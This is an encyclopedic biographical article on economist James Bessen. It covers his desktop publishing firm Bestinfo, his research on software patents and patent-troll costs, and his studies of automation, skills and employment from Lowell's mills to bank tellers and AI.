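# James Bessen, software entrepreneur and economist of technology

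## Bestinfo, the desktop publishing company (1983–1994)

James Bessen (born 1950) is an economist who studies how new technology spreads and who gains from it. He has taught at Boston University School of Law since 2004 and directs its Technology & Policy Research Initiative. He has a bachelor's degree from Harvard (1972) and took some graduate courses in economics, but has no doctorate. From 1983 to 1993 he ran a software company, Bestinfo. In his economic work, he still draws on that experience as evidence of how much work customers must do to benefit from a new technology and how small firms were once able to establish themselves alongside large ones.

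Bestinfo made desktop publishing software, which lets people lay out pages for print on a personal computer.

### Making a page before the personal computer

In a 2011 interview with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, *James Bessen on the Great Stagnation*, Bessen used the Sears catalog to explain the older process. Artists drew up a page and copywriters wrote the text. After various mockups, the material went to an outside typesetter, which returned the type on small pieces of photographic paper. Staff pasted these onto a layout and proofread it. For each round of corrections, the typesetter had to retype the passage and output it again, and someone had to paste in the new piece. Once there were no more changes, a camera room took a large photograph of the layout, which was used to make the printing plate.

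Computers came into use in typesetting in the early 1960s, and by the 1970s some publishers had large, sophisticated and very expensive systems. John W. Seybold's *The World of Digital Typesetting* (1985), a supplement to his handbook of the trade, lists hundreds of such products. One Harris system ran up to 30 terminals from a single computer. On many of these systems the operator did not work on an image of the page. Compugraphic sold a preview monitor for its EditWriter machines in 1980, and several vendors offered "batch" programs, which took the user's instructions all at once and made up the pages without further intervention.

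A WYSIWYG ("what you see is what you get") program shows the page on the screen roughly as it will print. When the user changes a headline or narrows a column, the program works out the new line breaks and displays the new page, which eliminates most retyping and repasting. Running such a program on an IBM PC also let a publisher use a standard machine, perhaps one it already owned, instead of a dedicated system. Publishers still used a typesetting machine to produce the type, and Superpage, one of Bestinfo's programs, sent it instructions from the PC.

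### The company and its market

Bessen wrote his program in 1983 at a community newspaper in Philadelphia and founded Bestinfo the same year to sell it. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as the company's founder, chief executive and chairman. By June 1985 the company had two programs for the IBM PC, Type Processor One and Superpage, and Seybold listed both. On his website, Research on Innovation, Bessen describes the buyers as high-end commercial publishers.

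Other vendors' prices give an idea of what such equipment cost. The Book Machine, a British system for authors who wanted to format their own books, sold for £5,980 (roughly $8,000) in about 1984 and had no WYSIWYG display, according to Tedium (2022). *For $10,000, you can put a type shop on your desk top*, a 1986 article in The Christian Science Monitor, quoted a consultant, David Goodstein, who expected the whole economics of publishing to change, and with it control over what got into print. In *How Big Companies Use Technology To Stifle Competition*, Bessen writes that Bestinfo and its competitors sold tools that let startups enter the publishing market, and that hundreds of new magazines and newspapers did so. This is a participant's estimate, made in an essay arguing that startups now have a harder time.

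Aldus, the Seattle company behind the much better known program PageMaker, at first pursued the same customers as Bestinfo. According to GeekWire, its founder, Paul Brainerd, and four engineers drove south from Seattle in early 1984 to pitch small newspapers and magazine publishers. The chains that were buying up many of those publications took years to decide on a purchase, and the five had enough savings for six months. Even later they expected to sell mainly to graphic designers and newspapers, but the calls came from churches, colleges, nonprofits and small businesses. Bestinfo stayed at the professional end of the market, so it presumably had far fewer possible buyers, each with more particular demands.

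Intergraph, a computer graphics firm, bought Bestinfo in 1993. In ACM SIGGRAPH's *Intergraph Corporation* (1990), the firm described its customers as working in fields from mapping and engineering to electronic publishing, so Bestinfo's programs fitted its existing business. Bessen stayed on as head of the Bestinfo Division until 1994, the year Aldus merged with Adobe.

### The claim to be first

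Bessen's CV credits Bestinfo with the "first WYSIWYG desktop publishing program". Research on Innovation calls the program the first *commercially successful* WYSIWYG publishing program for the PC. Lee writes of "one of the first desktop publishing systems", and Bessen's later essay describes Bestinfo as "one of the first desktop publishing firms". The evidence for these claims differs.

Bestinfo's program predated PageMaker. *The Seybold Report on Publishing Systems*, Seybold's trade newsletter, covered the Philadelphia company's program on February 13, 1984, under the headline "What You See Is Pretty Close to What You Get". The rest of the headline described a new pagination program for the IBM PC that also handled hyphenation and justification (breaking lines and spacing them out to an even margin). The next volume carried a nine-page article titled "Bestinfo: WYSIWYG on an IBM PC". PageMaker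 1.0 shipped in July 1985, according to GeekWire, seventeen months after the first Seybold article. In the supplement he compiled that June, Seybold still described Aldus, PageMaker's developer, as "a start-up company".

The supplement is useful for finding earlier rivals because Seybold tried to list every known product, including those no longer on sale. Near the end, he lists composition software available without a complete typesetting system. Bestinfo is the only company in that list whose programs he labels WYSIWYG. PagePlanner, a British page-layout program that also ran on the IBM PC, is dated 1983, but Seybold calls it simply a composition program. Studio Software's Do-It, a "layout designer" for the same computer, has no date. The entries are only a line or two long, so a missing label is weak evidence about what a user saw on the screen, but the list contains no obvious earlier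 WYSIWYG program for the IBM PC.

Systems for other computers complicate the claim that Bessen's program was first. Seybold dates two of them to 1983, one from Compugraphic built around Apple's Lisa, a desktop machine with a graphical screen, and one from Interleaf that handled text and graphics on a more powerful workstation. History of Information, in *The First Desktop Publishing Program, MacPublisher, is Introduced*, instead names a program that Bob Doyle and his family released for the Macintosh in 1984. MacPublisher had WYSIWYG layout for several columns of text and graphics, and it relied on QuickDraw, a set of drawing routines supplied with the Macintosh. The IBM PC came with nothing comparable, so programmers had to write more of the drawing code themselves. Apple only began selling the Macintosh in January 1984, so it is hard to place MacPublisher ahead of a program that Bessen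 had written in 1983.

The best-supported claim is that Bestinfo had the first WYSIWYG page-layout program for the IBM PC. Whether it was the first desktop publishing program depends on the definition. Brainerd came up with the phrase "desktop publishing" at an Aldus board meeting in late 1984, so it can be applied to a 1983 program only in hindsight, and some people would reserve it for the inexpensive combination of personal computer and laser printer for which Aldus sold its software. Lee's "one of the first" is therefore the wording least likely to mislead. Bestinfo lasted ten years and found a buyer, which most software startups do not. Aldus had far greater commercial success with PageMaker, and its merger with Adobe valued it at roughly $525 million.

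### What the customers needed

Bessen makes little use of the priority claim in his economics and draws far more on what happened after a sale. He told Lee he had expected that "we would create this software and people would just buy it". Instead, customers telephoned to ask Bestinfo to adapt the program to their needs, which Bessen called the big shock of going into business.

Customers also had to adapt. A publisher that made its corrections on screen no longer needed the same people working in the same order, and in the extreme case it reorganized the whole workplace. Bessen again cites the Sears catalog, which he says eliminated about a hundred jobs. He does not break the number down. Since an outside agency set the catalog's type, the hundred may well have included other kinds of work, such as paste-up, and excluded any jobs lost at the agency.

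*Reason*, a political magazine and a much smaller customer, told its readers in *Up Front* that it had composed nearly all of that issue's editorial pages on PCs with Superpage. The year before, the magazine had given its editors PCs for writing and editing manuscripts, which not everyone on the staff welcomed at first. It then moved page composition onto the same machines.

Bessen connects this experience with what the economist Timothy Bresnahan calls "co-invention," the inventing that users do to fit a general technology to their own business. On this view, a computer yields little by itself. The gain in productivity often comes from custom software and the organizational changes around it. Both take time and money, so a technology can be in wide use for years before its benefits show up in output or wages. Bessen found the same delay among the weavers of nineteenth-century Lowell.

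The need for custom programming evident in Bestinfo's telephone calls was probably peculiar to its end of the market. The company sold to large, demanding publishers, the customers most likely to want changes, while Aldus sold a standard product to people who took it more or less as it came. Buyers at both companies, however, had a lot to learn. A former Aldus support manager told GeekWire that many of the customers who needed help had never owned a computer before, and that Brainerd treated support as another feature of the product.

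### Typesetters and designers

By Bessen's account, newspapers began cutting jobs in their typesetting and composing departments in the late 1970s, before anyone could lay out a page on a PC. Typographers had well-paid blue-collar jobs and one of the most powerful unions in the country. Some of the cuts led to large strikes, and in other cases the papers bought out people's jobs. Systems such as those of Atex, Brainerd's former employer, let reporters and editors write and edit on video terminals instead of typewriters, so papers had much less reason to pay typesetters to key in the stories again. Desktop publishing brought the same change to publishers who could not have afforded an Atex system.

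Bessen describes the work as moving "upstream", from the people who set the page to the people who planned it. Demand for graphic designers and editors rose. Wages fell for one group and rose for another, so a count of typesetting jobs alone would not show the full effect. These changes do not show that displaced typesetters became designers, and Bessen does not claim that they did.

The designers' work kept changing. As publishing moved to the web, web designers began to replace some print designers, and by 2011 Bessen saw mobile designers replacing web designers. Each change made some skills less valuable before schools had worked out how to teach the next ones. He thinks this widens the pay gap. A few people teach themselves each new tool and do well, often as freelancers, because they face less competition than they would in an established profession. Others in the middle find their old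 skills are worth less. If the technology ever settles down, he expects standard training and a proper market for experienced workers to develop, and wages to grow faster as a result, though he acknowledged in the interview that the changes might never stop.

All of this comes from Bessen, who sold the software, and he gave no wage or employment figures for typesetters or designers in the interview. It is better evidence of how the mechanism worked than of how large its effect was.

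### A first article

Through publishing software, Bessen also saw how retailers used information about their customers. Lee, in *Bessen on Measuring Software-driven Growth*, records his example of the supermarket chain A&P, which could use a database to automatically tailor its advertising flyer to each neighborhood's residents and the goods in the local store. Bessen said this was possible with older methods, but at far too high a cost. He considered the case typical of information technology, which in his view tends to serve varied needs, whereas the great inventions of a century earlier supplied standard goods to everyone. He gives that variety as one reason to distrust statistics that show innovation slowing down, since a government statistician can hardly judge the quality of twelve kinds of apple.

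In the year of the sale to Intergraph, Bessen published an article on a related subject, "Riding the Marketing Information Wave", in the September–October 1993 issue of the *Harvard Business Review*. The eleven-page article, which he wrote as a software executive for other managers, is the earliest publication on his CV. The next item is a 1997 working paper on productivity and learning by doing for the Center for Economic Studies at the US Census Bureau. He left Intergraph between the two publications. After the sale, he also approached the economic theorist Eric Maskin, later his co-author of research on patents.

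## From software patents to Boston University School of Law

Bessen entered economics with money from the sale of Bestinfo. His CV lists him as a consultant from 1994 to 1996. Lee calls him a "self-trained academic economist", though one website wrongly credits him with a doctorate from Yale. In a 1997 working paper for the Census Bureau, he treated what workers learn on the job as a form of capital. By the end of the decade he was writing about patents with Eric Maskin, his former Harvard roommate, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2007.

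In 1998 Bessen founded Research on Innovation, which gave him an institutional affiliation before any university did. He listed it on his first paper with Maskin, and it helped fund that research, as did the National Science Foundation. EconPapers, in *Details about James Bessen*, lists eighteen of his papers in the organization's working-paper series, dated 2004 to 2011. Most are about patents, and a few are about the history of factory work. Neither his CV nor Boston University's profile, *James Bessen*, names another member, so the organization was probably little more than an outlet for Bessen and his co-authors.

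He was a visiting scholar at MIT's Sloan School of Management in 2002–3, before Boston University made him a lecturer in law. He spent the spring of 2005 at Bowdoin College as a visiting professor of economics, and from 2010 to 2013 he was a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society. These titles imply some teaching, but neither his CV nor his Boston University profile names a course he taught.

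### Why a firm may gain from being copied

The usual argument for patents starts from a single invention. A firm pays for the research, a competitor copies the result cheaply, and the price falls until the first firm cannot recover its costs. A firm that expects this will not do the research. A patent restores the incentive by forbidding the copying.

Bessen and Maskin (2000), in *Sequential Innovation, Patents, and Imitation*, accepted this argument for an isolated invention but doubted that it applied to software, computers and semiconductors. These industries had innovated quickly despite weak patent protection and free copying by competitors. Their innovation is sequential, meaning that each new product builds on the one before it, as Lotus 1-2-3 built on the VisiCalc spreadsheet and Microsoft's Excel on Lotus. Firms also try different approaches to the same problem, so two firms are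 more likely to solve it than one.

Suppose a firm working alone has a 50 percent chance of making the next advance, and progress stops at the first failure. Bessen and Maskin's formula for the expected number of advances is *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success at each step, so the firm can expect to make one. If a second firm has an independent 50 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 percent, and the expected number of advances rises to three.

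The first firm gains from having the second as a rival if advances are worth enough relative to the cost of attempting them. If each advance is worth $20 million and each attempt costs $1 million, a firm working alone expects one advance from two attempts, for a profit of $18 million. With a rival, the two firms copy each other's advances, and competition leaves each with, say, 40 percent of the value, while customers get the rest through lower prices. Each firm then expects $24 million from three advances and spends $4 million on four attempts, for a profit of $20 million. If an advance were worth only $10 million, the firm would earn the same with or without the rival.

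Bessen and Maskin argued in 2000 that licensing a rival, which defenders of patents can propose as a way for the patent holder to share in the extra advances, also creates a competitor. Suppose an advance is worth $10 million and competition is fiercer, so that each firm keeps only 30 percent. A firm that has just patented an advance can expect $18 million by keeping it to itself. If it licenses the rival, the two firms together can expect only $16 million, so no fee would make the license worthwhile. The rival stays out, and the industry can expect one further advance. Without patents, both firms would have found it profitable to keep doing research, and the industry could have expected three.

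In *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, the version published in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, Bessen and Maskin (2009) gave a different reason why licensing fails. The patent holder does not know whether the next round of research will cost its rival almost nothing or a lot. If it sets a fee low enough to attract a high-cost rival, it earns less than it could from a low-cost one. When high costs are rare, the patent holder makes more money by charging a higher fee, and the occasional high-cost rival never does the research. When high costs are common, it lowers the fee, licensing comes close to the best result for society, and having patents is better for society than having none.

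So the model does not show that patents are always harmful in a sequential industry. It also assumes that copying takes some time or investment. If imitators could enter immediately and for free, they would drive the inventor's revenue to zero, and Bessen and Maskin agree that some protection would be essential. They also assume that a patent is broad enough to block the next product, and they leave out what they think is the small benefit of the technical information that patents disclose. They wanted the law to stop "knockoff" copies while allowing similar products that add something, and suggested that copyright may have done this better for software than patents.

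The 2000 paper also offered some evidence from 23 major products, ranging from the transistor to the zipper. Innovation was fastest during and just after the period when most new firms entered the market. The effect was small, at about one additional innovation for every 30 or 40 entrants. Firms may also enter an industry because it is full of promising ideas, a problem that Bessen and Maskin tried to correct for statistically. The semiconductor industry fits their account more closely. Competing chip firms licensed whole patent portfolios to one another, often including future patents, and announced 34 such or similar agreements in 1975 alone. In the model, a promise to license every future patent has the same effect as having no patents.

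### Software patents and research spending

American courts extended patent protection to software in a series of decisions in the 1980s and 1990s, giving economists something close to an experiment. According to the usual theory, the firms that took out the new patents should have spent more on research and development (R&D).

In *An Empirical Look at Software Patents* (2007), Bessen and Robert Hunt of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia found that software patents had grown to 15 percent of all patents, but that software publishers held only 5 percent of them. Most went to large manufacturers in industries known for strategic patenting, where firms build up patents partly for use against one another. Growth in R&D, the number of programmers or productivity did not adequately explain the increase. They thought it more likely that software patents had become more cost-effective during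 the 1990s, perhaps because of the legal changes.

The working-paper version, *An Empirical Look at Software Patents* (2003), reported the more provocative result that firms with more software patents spent less on R&D relative to their size, as if they were substituting patents for research. Bessen and Maskin later cited this as evidence for their model. It is weaker evidence than the ownership figures, because firms cutting research for some other reason might also have chosen to patent more.

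Robert Hahn and Scott Wallsten objected that the definition of a software patent was far too broad and that strategic patenting could be good or bad for society. It might, for instance, make it easier for new firms to enter. Bessen and Hunt replied that they had tested for bias from reverse causation and found none, and that young or small firms generally did not respond differently to software patents. Poo-Caamaño and German, in *Software Patents*, later reproduced and extended part of the patent count, but their replication does not address the dispute about R&D.

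### Patents with unclear boundaries

Bessen's longest collaboration on patents has been with Michael Meurer, a law professor at Boston University. Their book *Patent Failure* (2008) examines whether patents work like other property. Neighbors can find out where a landowner's property ends, and according to Bessen and Meurer, patents on chemicals and drugs give similarly clear notice of what they cover, so the system works well for them. In most other fields, especially software and business methods, they argue that a firm may be unable to discover which patents apply to its product, or how much they cover, until it is sued. They conclude that most infringement is accidental, and note that courts rarely find that a defendant copied the invention.

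Their favorite example is the BlackBerry. NTP, a company founded by an unsuccessful wireless e-mail inventor and his patent attorney, sued the BlackBerry's maker, Research In Motion, over patents the firm had not known about while developing the device. NTP won at trial and settled for $612.5 million. The patent office later re-examined the patents and rejected the relevant claims, and NTP challenged that result. Peter Detkin of Intellectual Ventures, a large patent-holding company, responded that a patent's validity is no longer in doubt once it has survived a trial and an appeal.

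The book compares what large American firms gained from their own patents between 1984 and 1999 with what other people's patents cost them. In *The Direct Costs from NPE Disputes*, Bessen and Meurer (2012) summarize the book's finding that chemical and pharmaceutical patents paid off, but that costs exceeded gains in most industries, so the patent system acted as a tax on innovation.

Most of that cost falls outside legal fees. In *The Private Costs of Patent Litigation*, Bessen and Meurer (2007) estimated it from the fall in a company's share price around the day it was sued. The fall reflects the harm investors expect the suit to do to the business, such as lost sales or delayed products. The mean loss was $28.7 million per suit in 1992 dollars and the median $2.9 million, so a small number of very damaging cases account for much of the total. By the late 1990s the expected cost of being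 sued had risen to more than 14 percent of R&D spending. These are defendants' losses, and some of the money went to patent owners, who may have done research of their own. The comparison with R&D spending also doesn't show how many products never came to market.

### Two estimates of what patent trolls cost

*Patent Failure* covers a period before non-practicing entities (NPEs) brought many lawsuits. NPEs own patents without making products from them, and critics call them patent trolls. By 2012 they were filing around 60 percent of American patent suits.

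Bessen, Meurer and Jennifer Ford published a first estimate in 2011. They applied the share-price method to 2,887 lawsuit events and found that NPE suits had cost publicly traded companies about $80 billion a year in lost market value. They put the cost in terms of the companies' operating funds at about half that.

The second estimate, which circulated from 2012 and appeared in the *Cornell Law Review* in 2014, counts only direct costs, such as outside lawyers, settlements and license fees. The data came from RPX, a company that helps firms manage the risk of patent suits. RPX invited about 250 of its clients and other companies it dealt with to report their costs since 2005. Of these, 82 supplied figures on lawsuits, and 46 also reported on demands that never reached court. The Coalition for Patent Fairness, which has an interest in patent reform, paid part of the expense.

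Among the firms surveyed, a suit cost small and medium-sized companies (revenue under $1 billion) an average of $1.75 million and large ones $8.79 million. The medians were far lower, at $318,000 and $646,000. To estimate the national total, Bessen and Meurer used the survey to predict the cost of each suit in RPX's litigation database from the defendant's revenue, then added an allowance for demands settled out of court. The result was $3.17 million per defense for smaller firms and $7.59 million for large ones. Companies mounted 5,842 defenses against NPEs in 2011, about three-fifths of them by smaller firms if that year resembled the whole period. The estimated total for 2011 was $29 billion, up from about $7 billion in 2005. Bessen and Meurer assigned the whole expected cost of a suit to the year it was filed, and about half of the 2011 suits were still open at the time of the survey.

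According to RPX's *NPE Cost Study results* (2013), legal costs are more than half of the total in most NPE disputes but only 23 percent of the money spent across all disputes. The overall figure is skewed by a few very expensive cases, in which most of the money goes to the settlement.

### Schwartz and Kesan's objections

Two law professors, David Schwartz and Jay Kesan, published a critique in the same issue of the law review, *Analyzing the Role of Non-Practicing Entities in the Patent System* (2014). They rejected the charge that industry money had automatically tainted the study, but wanted to see more of the data, which RPX's staff had analyzed under Bessen and Meurer's direction to keep it confidential. They also understood that RPX had told the companies it invited that the results would be used in lobbying for patent reform.

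Schwartz and Kesan first objected to the sample. Companies become RPX clients because they expect expensive patent suits, and those with the largest bills had the most reason to respond. Of the respondents, 72 percent were publicly traded, compared with 14 percent of all companies that NPEs sued. Schwartz and Kesan concluded that the true figure was at most $29 billion and probably much lower.

Bessen and Meurer answered that frequent lawsuits do not make each one more expensive, and that practice might even make a company more efficient. They also compared the survey with outside data. Ten publicly listed NPEs had earned about $3.8 million in licensing revenue per defendant sued, which matched the average settlement in the survey after weighting for firm size. Schwartz and Kesan suspected that listed NPEs demand more than others, in which case the match would be evidence of the same bias,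 and they cited a 2013 survey by the patent bar's professional association in which NPE cases were substantially cheaper to defend than the average patent case.

Neither side could measure the bias. Adjusting for revenue corrects for the surplus of large companies in the sample, but not for any difference between RPX's contacts and other companies of the same size. The $29 billion figure is therefore safer to use as a high estimate than as a central one.

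Schwartz and Kesan's other main objection was to the word "cost". About 77 percent of the total consists of settlements and license fees, which economists class as transfers because one party gains what the other loses. The patent system is also meant to pay the owners of valid patents. On this view, the only clear losses to society are the defendants' legal costs, about $6.7 billion, and the legal costs of the NPEs and the courts, which the survey did not measure. They added that even the $6.7 billion figure means little without a comparison to suits between ordinary competitors.

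Bessen and Meurer replied that a company that infringes by accident has less to spend on research whether it pays a lawyer or a patent owner. They also examined the accounts of the listed NPEs. Independent inventors received only 5 percent of what defendants paid, while about 70 percent went to the two sides' legal costs and the NPEs' other operating expenses. If all NPEs were like these, about $20 billion of the $29 billion would be a social loss.

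Schwartz and Kesan found that three companies, InterDigital, Tessera and Rambus, earned more than three-quarters of that group's licensing revenue. All three had developed most of their patents in-house years earlier and had paid the inventors as employees, so they had little reason to pay outside inventors now. This is a good objection to the 5 percent figure. When Bessen and Meurer left the three companies out, the inventors' share rose to 21 percent. The share lost to legal and operating costs also rose, to 78 percent, so their broader claim that NPEs are an expensive way to pay inventors still held.

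Bessen and Meurer's reply was weaker on the definition of an NPE, which in RPX's database includes universities and individual inventors. They pointed out that universities bring only about 1 percent of the suits. But in Schwartz and Kesan's data for 2010, individuals enforcing their own patents, or companies they had formed to do so, accounted for 20 to 30 percent of suits by non-operating companies. The reply gives no estimate that excludes these suits. Bessen and Meurer argued that litigation is wasteful whoever starts it, which is a reason to count these suits but not to attribute them to trolls.

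### Influence on policy

Bessen and Meurer's first recommendation was to make patents clearer by enforcing the rule that claims must be definite and by restricting patents on business methods and other abstract processes. They also favored making losing plaintiffs in troll cases pay the defendant's legal fees more often, and protecting customers who merely use a technology from lawsuits over it.

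Boston University says that the White House and the Supreme Court have cited Bessen, but it does not name the report or the opinions. The report is most likely the White House's *Patent Assertion and US Innovation*, published in June 2013, a year after the $29 billion estimate first circulated. It found that companies whose business is asserting patents had, on balance, harmed innovation and economic growth, and it attributed part of their success to the difficulty of defining clear boundaries for software patents. *Patent Failure* makes the same diagnosis, but the agreement alone does not show that the White House took it from the book.

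## Automation, skills and jobs, from textile mills to AI

Bessen's research on work started with the cotton mills of Lowell, Massachusetts. The weavers there took years to learn to get the most out of their machines, a problem he had already seen among Bestinfo's customers.

### The weavers of Lowell

In 1842 the Lowell mills began giving each weaver three power looms to run instead of two. Bessen studied the effects in *More Machines or Better Machines?* (2008), a draft of a paper he published four years later. He used payroll records from one weaving room of the Lawrence Company. William Lazonick and Thomas Brush had transcribed the records for their own research. They run from December 1833 to December 1855, with some gaps, and show each weaver's monthly output and earnings and whether she could sign her name. The room had 144 looms throughout, and the company kept the same ones until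 1867, apart from some possible retrofitting. Even so, output per weaver-hour grew by 2.9 percent a year between 1835 and 1855, more than three-quarters in all.

To explain this growth, Bessen worked out how long each of a weaver's tasks took and how often it came up, partly by timing working looms in museums. Of the 2.9 percentage points, he attributed about 0.1 to the mill replacing labor with machines as wages rose and at most 0.3 to inventions and other technical changes, which leaves about 2.5 for what the weavers learned on the job. These two decades were unusual because the major loom inventions came before or after them. Over the whole century, he credited learning with about 1 percentage point of the 3.2 percent yearly growth. In the published version, *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (2012), he again concluded that much of the growth came from better workers,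 who needed less time to monitor their looms.

A weaver with three looms had to anticipate stoppages and fix errors before they ruined much cloth. At first the weavers could not keep up, so the mills slowed the looms by about 15 percent and took about a year and a half to return to the old speed. The lost output came to about 15 percent of a year's production per loom, which Bessen treats as the mills' investment in training. By 1842 cloth had become cheaper relative to wages, so the mills lost less by temporarily producing less. They could also keep experienced weavers longer. Bessen (2003) found in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers* that the earlier weavers were mostly literate farm girls who stayed only for a time. Afterwards the mills hired more local residents, including illiterate and Irish women, who learned more slowly but stayed longer.

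Some historians have described the third loom as exploitation, saying the mills simply made the women work harder. Bessen replies that the weavers had the strongest incentive to work hard in June and July 1842, before the mill cut the piece rate, yet their productivity did not clearly rise until early 1844. This is good evidence that they had to learn something first, but it doesn't show that they were well paid for it. The piece rate ended up 28 percent lower, so a weaver running three looms at the old speed earned only about 8 percent more for producing 50 percent more cloth.

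Weavers' hourly wages were 9.6 percent higher in 1855 than in 1835. In an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Bessen (2015) argues that factory wages stagnated for decades because skills and training were not yet standardized. When every employer uses a new technology differently, what a worker learns in one job is worth little in the next, so employers have little reason to bid up her pay. Weavers' wages rose sharply relative to other workers' late in the century. High immigration may also have held wages down earlier, and the records of a single mill cannot separate the two causes.

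### Learning by Doing

Bessen applied the lesson of Lowell to computers in his book *Learning by Doing* (2015), on which the magazine article draws. He argues that an invention brings large gains only after many ordinary people have learned to use it, mostly at work, and that their wages rise only once there is a proper market for their new skills. Until then, a few workers who can teach themselves do well, as he had seen among graphic designers after desktop publishing displaced typesetters.

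The economist Gary Burtless objected that if employers were short of skilled workers, they would offer more money, but the median wage was not rising. Bessen answers that employers do pay more to people who have the skills, but the median worker doesn't have them. Between 1982 and 2012, wages in office and health care occupations, where many people use computers, grew much faster for the top tenth of earners than for the median worker. A shortage can therefore exist alongside a flat median wage. But the wage figures would look much the same if computers had instead made the most talented people more productive. In that case, better training would help less than Bessen hopes.

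Most of his proposed remedies are meant to make skills portable. He favors common standards for new technology and cites with approval the materials handling industry's plan for a national center to certify what workers have learned through experience.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American employment was in occupations at high risk of automation within a decade or so. Bessen's best-known counterexample is the bank teller. Banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and rapidly added more from the mid-1990s, until the United States had over 400,000. The machines took over much of what tellers did, but the number of tellers did not fall.

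A branch in the average urban market needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time dealing with customers, such as small businesses, that the bank could sell other services to.

Multiplying the two urban figures gives about 7 percent fewer tellers, so the new branches made up for most of the loss. But Bessen (2015), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, calculated that full-time-equivalent teller jobs had grown nationally by 2 percent a year since 2000. Cheaper branches were probably not the only reason, since governments also loosened restrictions on where banks could open branches during the 1980s and 1990s.

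Teller employment has since declined. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, which gave banks a reason to open more, but customers who bank online or by phone seldom need a branch, and banks have closed many of them. The example still disproves the idea that automating a job's main task must eliminate the job. But it is a poor guide to how long the job will last, and any account of it that omits the later decline is incomplete.

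### Computers in 317 occupations

Because one occupation is weak evidence, Bessen also used census data in the same paper to follow 317 occupations from 1980 to 2013. He measured computer use from surveys in 1984, 1989, 1993 and 1997 that asked people whether they used a computer at work. The average level of computer use was associated with about 0.9 percent faster employment growth a year. The association also held for occupations with many routine tasks and for those in the middle of the pay scale, where other economists had blamed computers for job losses.

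However, an occupation grew more slowly the more other workers in its industry used computers. If software lets an accountant do work that once went to a clerk, the accountant's job may be safer and the clerk's less so. The net effect on total employment was −0.07 percent a year, practically nothing, but well-paid jobs tended to increase and low-paid ones to decrease. Computer use was also associated with wider pay gaps within occupations, enough to account for 40 percent of the growth since 1990 in the gap between the 90th percentile of all wages and the median.

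These are associations, and some of the causation may run the other way, since in Bessen's own model developers have more reason to write software for an occupation that is already growing. The study also leaves out effects beyond the industry, such as work that cheap communications allowed firms to send abroad. The study is better evidence that computers had not caused mass unemployment by 2013 than of how many jobs they created.

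### When demand makes up for the lost work

Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, asked why the same kind of progress adds jobs in one period and removes them in another. His answer is the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Employment in an industry equals the quantity it sells divided by what each worker produces. If competition makes the price fall in step with productivity, then for small changes:

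*change in employment ≈ (elasticity − 1) × gain in productivity*

Suppose productivity rises by 10 percent and the price falls by about as much. If the price elasticity of demand is 2, customers buy about 20 percent more. Each worker makes 10 percent more, so the industry needs about 10 percent more workers. If the elasticity is 0.5, customers buy only 5 percent more, and employment falls by about 5 percent.

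The assumption about prices matters because a firm with little competition could leave its price unchanged and keep the savings as profit. It would then sell the same amount with about 9 percent fewer workers, however elastic demand is.

In a companion chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), Bessen explains why elasticity tends to fall over time. People put different values on different uses of a product. When cloth is expensive, a family may buy only its most necessary clothing, and a lower price makes many more uses worthwhile, down to curtains. Once cloth is so cheap that the family has nearly all it wants, another price cut sells very little more. Bessen's estimates for three American industries, which he calls very rough, follow this course:

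| Industry | Elasticity at the start | Elasticity at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The formula implies that a 10 percent productivity gain would have raised cotton employment by about 11 percent in 1810 and cut it by almost 10 percent in 1995. Over the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed far more people. Later, demand no longer kept up with productivity. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from over 300,000 to 16,000 in cotton and synthetic fabrics, and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in steel. Imports account for some of the decline. Employment dropped below the model's predictions in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995.

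The model closely fits the history of demand in all three industries, but a flexible curve will often fit a few series that rise steadily for a century. Bessen offers a better test in the 2017 draft of *Automation and Jobs*. If demand for manufactured goods is nearly satisfied and demand for many services is not, computers should eliminate more jobs in manufacturing than elsewhere. Between 1984 and 2007, computer use was associated with significant job losses in manufacturing and a weak increase in employment in other industries.

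### What happened to Dutch workers

An industry can add jobs while some of its workers lose theirs. Bessen and three economists in the Netherlands, Maarten Goos, Anna Salomons and Wiljan van den Berge, studied how automation affects individual workers. Their study, *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (2025), combines Dutch records on workers with data on automation spending by firms in every private industry outside finance, from 2000 to 2016. An early version included 36,490 companies with around 5 million workers, according to Gizmodo.

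Firms tend to buy automation in large, occasional bursts, so the four economists could treat each burst as an event and follow the people who already worked at the firm. They compared how these workers' fortunes changed with how the fortunes of similar workers changed at firms that were not automating at the time, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effects of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. It cannot fully rule out that a firm automated because something else about its business was changing.

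After an automation event, workers were more likely to leave their employer. Over five years, workers lost on average wage income equal to 9 percent of one year's earnings, mainly because they worked fewer days. That average includes people who kept their jobs, so those who left must typically have lost much more. The losses were larger at smaller firms and for older and middle-educated workers. In *Automatic Reaction* (2023), an earlier summary of the study, Bessen and his co-authors reported that wage rates hardly changed and that benefits replaced only part of the lost income. They also found that automation displaced far fewer people than mass layoffs do, and more gradually.

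Spending on computers caused no such losses, which agrees with Bessen's study of occupations. In *Firm-Level Automation* (2020), the same four economists found that employment and revenue grew faster at automating firms than at other firms, although employment growth slowed markedly around the time they automated. Growth at the firm was evidently not enough to protect everyone who already worked there. Bessen and his colleagues disclosed that Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supported his share of the research, though a technology company is unlikely to have wanted the main result.

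### Artificial intelligence and young workers

Journalists now regularly quote Bessen on AI and jobs. Boston University lists three articles from early 2026 that quote him: the *Wall Street Journal*'s "Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don't Bet on It Now" in February, Politico's "Why Washington is hamstrung on protecting workers from AI" in March, and CNN's "The demise of software engineering jobs has been greatly exaggerated" in April. Editors write headlines, and two of these are more sweeping than Bessen's position in his research. He has also surveyed startups that make AI products.

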